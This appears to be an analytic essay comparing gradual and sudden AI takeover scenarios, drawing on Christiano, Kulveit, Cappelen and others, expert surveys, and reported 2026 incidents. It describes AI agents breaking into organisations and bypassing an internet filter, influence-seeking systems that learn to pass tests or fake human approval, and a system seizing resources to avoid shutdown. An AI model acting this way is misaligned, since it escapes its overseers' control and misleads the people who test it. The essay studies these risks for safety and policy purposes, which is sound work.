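The first complaint goes a little too far as a description of the two papers. Kasirzadeh draws her accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and says it is an open problem how to tell when negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Her scenario for 2040 includes rival blocs, riots and wars. Citizens also resist surveillance, but governments respond by watching them more closely. So her account includes resistance, but hardly any that works. Jedlička is right that this is implausible over so many years, since even bad governments pass a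 few useful laws.

Kulveit and colleagues could give a better answer, because their argument explains why resistance might fail. A strike works when the employer needs the strikers. Studios in 2023 couldn't make most of their programmes without writers, but a strike by people whom software has already replaced costs their former employer nothing. The same is true of revolutions if machines do the policing. Jedlička's examples fit this reply rather well, since he grants that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived.

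The disagreement is then largely about timing. In the threshold example, suppose that people recognize the danger and raise repair to 10 points a year. If they do this after five years, resilience holds at 80. After fourteen years, it holds at 44, barely enough for the country to survive a shock of 40. After sixteen years, it is too late. Jedlička can point to protests already under way, long before machines have replaced most workers. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that the early protests are small because the losses are still small.

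Differences between countries raise a similar problem. Christiano expected that some states would restrict AI and fall behind economically and militarily. How quickly they fall behind is crucial. European countries have restricted genetically modified crops for decades at a bearable cost, but those crops offer little military advantage. If a cautious country can last for thirty years, it preserves people who know how to run a tax office by hand, and others could learn from them, but it preserves very little if it lasts for only three.

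Conflict could also make matters worse. A violent struggle over AI might be the shock that a weakened society can't absorb, or might persuade a frightened government to automate its police. Jedlička concedes much of this, writing that failed revolts can strengthen the existing order, that a gradual decline could last a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that societies might not correct themselves in time when facing machines more intelligent than people. His paper makes a smooth and unopposed loss of control look unlikely, but it gives much less reason to think that people would win.

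### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, the leading AI companies had to respond to serious failures of their own, a small test of whether people correct the failures they can see. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted external tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes.

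On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced that it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026).

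These decisions are the kind of negative feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual scenarios. They came within weeks and delayed products that the companies badly wanted to sell. It is less clear whether repair kept up with damage. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after judging it to be its first model with critical hacking ability, and the agent got past the filter less than three weeks later.

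There are also signs of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, days after OpenAI announced its wider pause. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company still suspended some of its work in August. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

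The pauses are weaker evidence about gradual failures, because each failure that led to a pause was an event somebody could identify. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. As a technology company, Hugging Face could recognise a break-in and had reason to report it. Someone whose loan application is unfairly rejected by software may never find out, and no developer stops a training run because of it. OpenAI's engineers could also still work without the systems they had paused, which would no longer be true in a gradual takeover.

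### What governments did

Governments moved more slowly and in different directions. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. No court can enforce it, and Trump vowed around the same time never to "stifle" AI. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of the companies, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). A New York law on the most advanced AI models takes effect in January 2027.

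The agreement with companies is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's statement called it simply an AI dialogue. The accord and the dialogue, both named after a technology that doesn't clearly exist yet, look like early examples of the anticipation that interests Jedlička. But his social singularity requires responses that change how companies develop or use AI, and a voluntary agreement may not do that.

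China has also acted on one of the slower harms. Its rules on AI services that imitate human relationships took effect on 15 July, and ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some humanlike agents before then, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to gain cultural influence partly through people's attachment to such companions, so the rules are some evidence that a government can respond before a disaster occurs.

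Jedlička thought the European Union might be better placed than others to soften the effects of automation. In July the EU introduced new bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but it postponed the duties of companies whose AI systems it classes as high-risk (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These systems include software that decides whether people are creditworthy, so a European bank that lets an AI system decide on loans will not face those duties until December 2027.

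## How the scenarios are compared

A takeover can begin gradually, like the thirty-year scenario of the bank, the finance ministry and the police force, and end suddenly, like the eleven-week scenario in which an AI system cuts off a capital's power. Each scenario is a clear case of one type, but anyone who ranks the two types by probability assumes that they are always separate outcomes.

### Slow dependence with a sudden end

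Christiano describes such a case in the second half of *What failure looks like*. He starts with behaviour that tends to expand its own influence, like that of a company obsessed with growth. Training searches through a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. Developers deploy the systems with high scores, so a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, and developers can't easily tell it from one that simply does its job.

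Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals could lead to influence-seeking, whereas the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a system little by little, so the system might acquire roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to raise its score. On balance he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear unless people worked to prevent it. His story then goes as follows:

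1. Influence-seeking systems do useful work and look harmless, so people give them more of it.
2. Now and then one fails openly. An automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a police system seizes resources to avoid being shut down.
3. People test for bad behaviour and remove the systems that fail. The ones that remain include those best at passing tests. Eventually the testing needs AI too, and the testing systems may have the same fault.
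4. Society becomes so dependent that it couldn't recover if many automated systems failed together. Systems that behaved well because it brought them influence now have less reason to.
5. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few systems to fail, and these failures set off others until people can't restore control.

Under the definitions used here, this is a sudden takeover if people could still have regained control the week before the crisis. But the crisis would have been survivable without the years of dependence, so a historian might reasonably focus mostly on those years. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that nothing obeys it. They might have lost control that morning or five years earlier. To classify the case, we would need to know whether the systems would have obeyed such an order if it had been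 given earlier.

One commenter on the essay worried that its wording lets readers imagine a takeover without robot armies. If most military force is automated by then, even a slow loss of control leaves AI systems in control of that force. The thirty-year scenario leaves this out because parliament gives up when it finds it can't collect taxes. If parliament had persisted, the police software might have mattered more than the tax software.

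A continuous takeoff can also be quick. Suppose AI goes from helping office workers to running most of the economy in four years, with no single breakthrough, while several companies' systems stay roughly level. Governments see the danger but keep handing over work because their rivals do. Native American leaders faced a similar problem when they invited European armies into their wars with one another, although many understood the threat to their independence. Losing control this way counts as gradual because no single step is decisive, but a government would have less time to respond than it usually takes to build a nuclear power station.

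How people classify the mixed cases can decide which kind of takeover looks more probable. Suppose the chance of a purely sudden takeover is 3 percent, the chance of a purely gradual one is 4 percent, and the chance of slow dependence with a sudden end is 5 percent. Someone who classifies by the ending gets 8 percent for sudden takeover and 4 percent for gradual, while someone who classifies by the cause gets 3 percent for sudden and 9 percent for gradual. They disagree about which kind is more likely even though they give every scenario the same probability. Adding the first person's 8 percent for sudden takeover to the second person's 9 percent for gradual counts the mixed cases twice and gives a total of 17 percent instead of 12. It is safer to give the mixed cases their own figure.

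### Sorting by features and assumptions

A 2021 typology compares seven published takeover scenarios by three variables: whether AI capability jumps suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems' goals go wrong.

| Scenario | Sudden jump in capability | Systems that take over | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's | Yes | One | A badly chosen target, or a goal that arises by accident in training |
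| Several systems do so within months and divide up industry | Yes | Many | Maximum production |
| Systems pursue what people can measure | No | Many | Measures fairly close to what people want |
| Systems make the world look good to human judges | No | Many | Human approval, which the systems learn to fake |
| Automated companies form a self-sustaining economy | No | Many | Maximum production |
| Influence-seeking systems fail together in a crisis | No | Many | Goals that arise by accident in training |
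| One project pulls ahead after AI has spread widely | No | One | Either a badly chosen target or an accidental goal |

The eleven-week scenario belongs in the top row and the thirty-year scenario in the third. Speed in this table means the speed of takeoff, which can differ from how quickly people lose control. In Christiano's crisis, for example, people lose control very quickly without a sudden jump in capability. Using the table to estimate how many scenarios end suddenly would therefore give the wrong number.

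A follow-up to the typology examines what else each scenario assumes. In the eleven-week scenario, the system starts with almost nothing and has to defeat people who are trying to stop it, so it needs exceptional abilities. In the thirty-year scenario, people give the software its power, so it needs much less ability. But that scenario requires an explanation of why banks and ministries keep using the software for decades despite signs of trouble, and the usual explanation is competition.

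There are historical precedents both for competition being strong enough to keep a dangerous technology in use and for it being too weak. Governments built nuclear weapons and then mostly refrained from using them, because the danger was obvious and immediate. They kept burning fossil fuels after the first good evidence of climate change, because the benefits came at once and the harm came later and fell on everybody. The thirty-year scenario is more like fossil fuels. A series of attacks by AI systems might be more like nuclear weapons, in which case people would probably stop deploying the systems involved.

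The slow scenarios also require that quick fixes to bad behaviour work for a while and then stop working. People keep control if fixes always work, and they may give up on the technology if fixes never work, because early failures are then frequent and alarming. The dangerous case is in between, when each fix works well enough for people to trust the system with something more important. How well fixes work hardly matters in the eleven-week scenario, because nobody has time to try more than a few.

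Other typologies would divide the two scenarios differently. *TASRA* (2023) classifies harms mainly by what a technology's creators intended, but has a separate type for harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible. The thirty-year scenario fits that type, while in the eleven-week scenario the company that built the system is clearly responsible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists human enfeeblement among accumulative risks and the gaming of badly specified targets among misalignment risks, but the police software involves both. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls the categories in existing overviews fairly subjective. The number of categories that favour one kind of takeover is therefore weak evidence of how likely it is.

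### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin from the opposite end. They take a two-premise argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then classify the ways in which one of these premises could turn out false:

- In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming powerful enough.
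- In a cultural plateau, people ban the research that would make it so.
- In alignment, AI becomes extremely powerful but has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- In oversight, some powerful systems have dangerous goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity needs only one of these stories to succeed. The probability of destruction is the probability that the technical plateau fails, times the probability that the cultural plateau fails given that the technical one has, and so on through all four. If each has a 0.5 chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the result is about 6 percent. For the result to be below 1 percent, each story needs, on average, about a 68 percent chance of success under the same condition. The method is useful against vague optimism because it requires an optimist to say which story will save us.

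Applied to the two scenarios, the four stories give quite different protection.

| Survival story | Eleven-week scenario | Thirty-year scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Prevents it, if AI can't design much better AI | May not prevent it, since moderately capable software could be enough |
| Cultural plateau | An earlier accident could lead to a ban | People may never see an accident alarming enough to justify a ban |
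| Alignment | The system has no wish to seize control | Each institution also has to choose its targets well |
| Oversight | Engineers have to find every copy within weeks | Officials can find the faults but can't do without the software |

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a related objection in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). She argues that the model assumes decisive risks, in Kasirzadeh's sense, and neglects accumulative ones. If the danger comes from many connected AI systems, a technical plateau doesn't remove it. She compares this to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but for a long time a bank that ran short could borrow from the others. Small failures didn't lead to stricter rules, because the system as a whole still seemed to work.

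An accident is therefore a poor trigger for a ban meant to prevent gradual risks, because it may come only after society has become too fragile to withstand it. Vredenburgh suggests testing for that fragility directly, as central banks do with stress tests that estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. In the thirty-year scenario, the finance ministry could run a comparable test by collecting taxes without its software for a week every year. She acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to measure a whole society's vulnerability to AI.

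Cappelen and colleagues reply that a risk can accumulate and still end abruptly, since AI systems might slowly gather power and then destroy humanity all at once. They also say their model covers slow routes because it spans such a long period, which Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment* is the next few thousand years. If weak AI systems caused extinction over several centuries, Cappelen and colleagues would say that no technical plateau had occurred, because the systems had proved powerful enough to do so.

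This makes the model consistent but harder to use. Engineers could observe that AI had stopped improving, but nobody could call it a plateau without knowing what the existing systems would do to society over centuries. The long horizon also makes the model unsuitable for ranking the two scenarios, because its result would be the same whether most of the risk came from events lasting eleven weeks or thirty years.

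The philosopher Leonard Dung raised a different problem, that the four stories may leave out other ways to survive. If many superhuman AI systems exist, for example, friendly ones might restrain the rest. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, though they doubt that it is far too high. In their simple model of Dung's case, each AI system has a 50 percent chance of having goals that suit humans. If one system controls everything, humanity has a 50 percent chance of survival. If many systems bargain over the world's resources, friendly systems get about half, and humanity probably survives with a share.

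On this model, the thirty-year scenario, which involves many systems, is less dangerous than a takeover by a single system. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, or the hostile ones might easily kill people despite the friendly ones. Systems that serve people might also be less capable because of the restrictions on them. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that they can't say which arrangement is safer.

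### Tracing a failure to its end

Engineers often examine a dangerous system by asking how a fault would start, how it would spread, and what would contain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adapts this approach to AI and argues that every step from a local failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence. For instance, proving that AI could cause a continental blackout doesn't prove that people would never restore the power.

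They consider three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation that nobody can reverse, and the permanent loss of people's influence over the future. They then divide the probability of reaching any of these into two parts:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes after a catastrophe. The eleven-week scenario contributes to the product if the blackout is severe enough to count as a catastrophe. The thirty-year scenario contributes to the final term. Sienicki and Sienicki assign no probabilities, so the numbers in this example are invented. If the chance of a catastrophe is 4 percent and Q is 0.75, catastrophes contribute 4 percent times 0.25, or 1 percent. If the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe is 2 percent, the total is 3 percent.

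This framework handles the mixed cases better than the typologies do. Suppose the chance of a cyberattack shutting down the electricity grid is 4 percent now and will still be 4 percent in thirty years. Today engineers could probably restart the grid by hand, so Q might be 0.9 and the risk of permanent loss 0.4 percent. After thirty years of dependence on software, Q might be 0.4, which would raise the risk to 2.4 percent. The catastrophe is sudden in both cases, and the increase in risk comes entirely from the gradual loss of people's ability to recover.

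Q can also mislead. Suppose better security reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 3 percent, mainly by preventing the milder ones. Because the remaining catastrophes are worse, Q falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The risk of permanent loss has fallen from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, but someone who looked only at Q would think society had become more fragile.

Neither example scenario explains why people couldn't later regain control. The eleven-week scenario ends when the government withdraws its order, but the government might spend the next five years building a power system that the AI can't reach. In the thirty-year scenario, parliament could train a new generation of tax officials. Sienicki and Sienicki's framework requires a reason why such efforts must fail before either scenario counts as an existential outcome. This requirement is fair, though hard to satisfy for any event that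 hasn't happened. It is also stricter than the definition of takeover used here, which doesn't require the loss of control to be permanent.

The framework gives no probabilities, so it can't rank the scenarios, but it does identify the estimates a ranking would need. For the eleven-week scenario, the most uncertain estimate is probably whether a system could acquire enough power before anyone stopped it. For the thirty-year scenario, it is whether people would keep any way to take back control.

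### What experts expect

In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance. They contacted 135 people and received 75 responses, according to *survey on ai existential risk scenarios*. They asked each person to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The figures below are averages.

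| Scenario, as described to respondents | Average probability |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world | 16% |
| Many influence-seeking AI systems fail catastrophically (second half of Christiano's essay) | 16% |
| AI systems pursue easily measured goals and people permanently lose some influence (first half) | 18% |
| A war made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse of AI | 26% |
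| Other scenarios | 25% |

The sudden scenario and the purely gradual, measured-goals scenario are nearly equal, at 16 and 18 percent. But if the influence-seeker scenario counts as sudden because it ends suddenly, sudden takeover gets 32 percent and gradual takeover 18. If it counts as gradual because of its long build-up, the figures are 16 and 34 percent. The question's wording favoured sudden takeover, since respondents had to exclude from the measured-goals scenario any case in which either of the other two takeovers also occurred.

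Respondents disagreed much more than the averages suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more, and 89 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least two scenarios. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Sixty-nine percent said they had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system since entering the field, but this may be only because they had since heard of other scenarios that could happen first.

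The researchers who answered already worked on the dangers of AI, and nearly half of those contacted didn't answer. The survey also took place years before any AI agent broke into a server. Respondents had to assume that a catastrophe had occurred, so their answers don't measure how likely one is. Someone who puts the total risk at 1 percent could give the same answers as someone who puts it at 50 percent. The survey is most useful as a record of how divided the field already was in 2020.

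Most surveys of experts ask about the total risk but not how a takeover would happen. *Astral Codex Ten*, the blog that published *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, compared the 2020 survey with two older ones. In a survey of 550 people from 2012 to 2014, those in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 20 percent, while technical researchers put it at 7 percent. In a survey of 1,634 experts a few years later, 5 percent predicted an extremely bad outcome. Neither result distinguishes a takeover that happens over weeks from one that happens over decades.

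Some respondents have objected to this omission. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven says he regrets taking part in a later AI Impacts survey because it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is still important to know whether most AI researchers are worried. Both have a point, but we can't tell from researchers' overall level of worry whether a sudden or gradual takeover is more likely.

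*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that data on which scenarios experts find most plausible are still lacking. Its survey found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that the least familiar were also the least worried. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read them. Either way, arguments about sudden takeover have had far more attention than those about gradual takeover, and familiarity with them could make the sudden scenario seem more probable than it is. A better survey would describe the mixed cases separately, ask for the probability of each route as well as its share of the total, and put the same questions to people outside the field.

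### Observations that would favour each scenario

Expert opinion is a substitute for evidence about the scenarios themselves. Some of that evidence will arrive well before any takeover does.

| Observation | Favours sudden takeover | Favours gradual takeover | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability growth | Each doubling takes less time than the last, including in tasks outside software | Growth stays steady or slows while use keeps spreading | A steady rise in capability can still end in a sudden crisis |
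| Concentration among developers | One project gains a lead that rivals can't close | Many projects stay level, and competition pushes institutions to adopt their systems | Many companies may use copies of the same model, which could all fail together |
| Warning incidents | Systems gain resources secretly and keep them after a task ends | Incidents are small and scattered, with nobody clearly responsible | Few incidents may mean that systems are safe, or that they are waiting |
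| Success of correction | A fix for one model fails on the next, more capable one | Fixes work on visible faults while people become less able to work without AI | Fixing small faults can remove the warnings that would prompt larger reforms |

An observation favours one scenario over the other to the extent that it is more likely if that scenario is coming. Suppose someone thinks a gradual takeover is twice as likely as a sudden one, then sees each doubling of capability take less time than the last. If that observation is three times as likely before a sudden takeover as before a gradual one, the odds change from 2 to 1 in favour of gradual to 3 to 2 in favour of sudden. If one company has also pulled ahead, the person shouldn't apply another factor of three for that, since the faster growth may have produced the lead.

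How much a lead matters depends on what else speeds up. If AI research runs ten times as fast as it does now and everything else stays the same, a company one year ahead has an advantage equal to ten years of progress at today's pace. But if rivals also copy its discoveries ten times as fast, its lead is no more valuable than a one-year lead is now. The actual advantage is probably somewhere in between, because AI can speed up research more easily than it can speed up building factories or passing laws.

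Warning incidents are the hardest to interpret. Christiano points out that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and so would seem to be succeeding until a very large one occurred. The break-in at Hugging Face is useful evidence partly because it was visible and embarrassing. If developers learn from it, a secret takeover by similar systems becomes less likely. However, most of the agents were copies of one model, and hundreds of them turned to the same target within hours. Software that different institutions have bought separately could fail in the same way.

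The most informative test would be to apply the same correction to several generations of AI. For instance, developers could train a model not to break into other computers, then check whether the same training still works on more capable successors when they are given impossible tasks. If the training stopped working, that would favour a sudden takeover. If it kept working while fewer and fewer officials could do their jobs without AI, that would favour a gradual one. METR's time horizons measure how long a task AI can complete, but not whether such training keeps working or how much officials depend on AI.

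### Why the less probable scenario may deserve more effort

Governments and research funders don't have to put most of their money into the more probable scenario. What matters is how much harm a given amount of effort prevents:

harm prevented = probability × severity × share of the risk removed

In this example, severity is on a scale where human extinction counts as 100, and all the numbers are invented.

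| | Sudden takeover | Gradual takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 6% |
| Severity | 90 | 50 |
| Share of the risk that a fixed budget removes | 10% | 5% |
| Expected harm prevented | 0.18 | 0.15 |

A gradual takeover is three times as probable here, but spending the budget on preventing a sudden one does slightly more good. If the budget removed 5 percent of either risk, the figures would be 0.09 and 0.15, and gradual takeover would be the better target. A funder therefore needs to know more than which takeover is more probable.

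The severity of a gradual takeover is also disputed. People often picture it as comfortable, with excellent statistics and no violence, but Vredenburgh argues that a future in which most people have very poor lives could be as bad as extinction. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such a future would be stable, because AI systems that competed with people for resources until people were barely surviving would have the same reason to take the rest. If they are right, a gradual takeover may end in extinction more often than its early decades suggest, and the 50 in the table is too low.

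The sudden scenario leaves little time to respond once warning signs appear, which is a reason to work on it early. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares this to driving. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 42 metres before touching the brake, and better brakes don't shorten that distance. In the eleven-week scenario, a government that starts drafting a plan after the copies appear abroad is probably too late. The page also lists a counterargument, that AI could help people detect and respond to problems faster. But somebody would first have to build those defences and authorise them to act.

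A gradual takeover leaves more time to respond, but people may waste it because each step looks harmless. Vredenburgh explains how this weakens the precautionary principle, which says roughly to avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Suppose 1,000 institutions each adopt an AI system, and each adoption independently adds a 0.01 percent chance of disaster. The total risk is about 9.5 percent, high enough for most people to object. But a regulator who considers each adoption separately, and acts only on risks above 1 percent, will approve every one. To act in time, the regulator has to judge the whole series of decisions together, which governments have found difficult with climate change.

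The two scenarios also call for different measures, and some of them conflict. Governments could guard against a sudden takeover by requiring tests before a powerful model is released, limiting its access to the internet, and rehearsing the shutdown of data centres. They could guard against a gradual one by requiring banks to keep loan officers, checking police statistics against independent surveys of victims, and slowing the adoption of AI where it replaces officials. Restricting the most powerful AI to one closely guarded project might make secret copying harder, but it would also give one system the lead that a sudden takeover needs. Encouraging many competing developers would reduce that lead but increase the pressure on every institution to automate.

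Some philosophers have suggested that rapid automation could be safer than slow automation because mass unemployment would create support for a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that protests against automation have usually led to delays rather than permanent bans, with exceptions such as New Jersey's rule against drivers pumping their own petrol, and that rapid automation would also make AI harder to give up. They would prefer to prepare a ban in advance and introduce it after an accident that nobody intended. Vredenburgh worries that a regulator might then keep safety rules loose in the hope that an accident would create support for the ban, which would treat the victims as a mere means.

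Preserving the ability to run essential services without AI would help in all the cases. A city whose engineers can restart the grid by hand is harder to blackmail, and a ministry that still employs tax officials can replace its software. If influence-seeking systems fail together in a crisis, these engineers and officials might be the only people who can keep the disaster from becoming a permanent loss of control. Christiano thought that reducing a society's dependence on fragile machines might be very expensive, because the society would have to pay for years to maintain skills that the software normally makes unnecessary.
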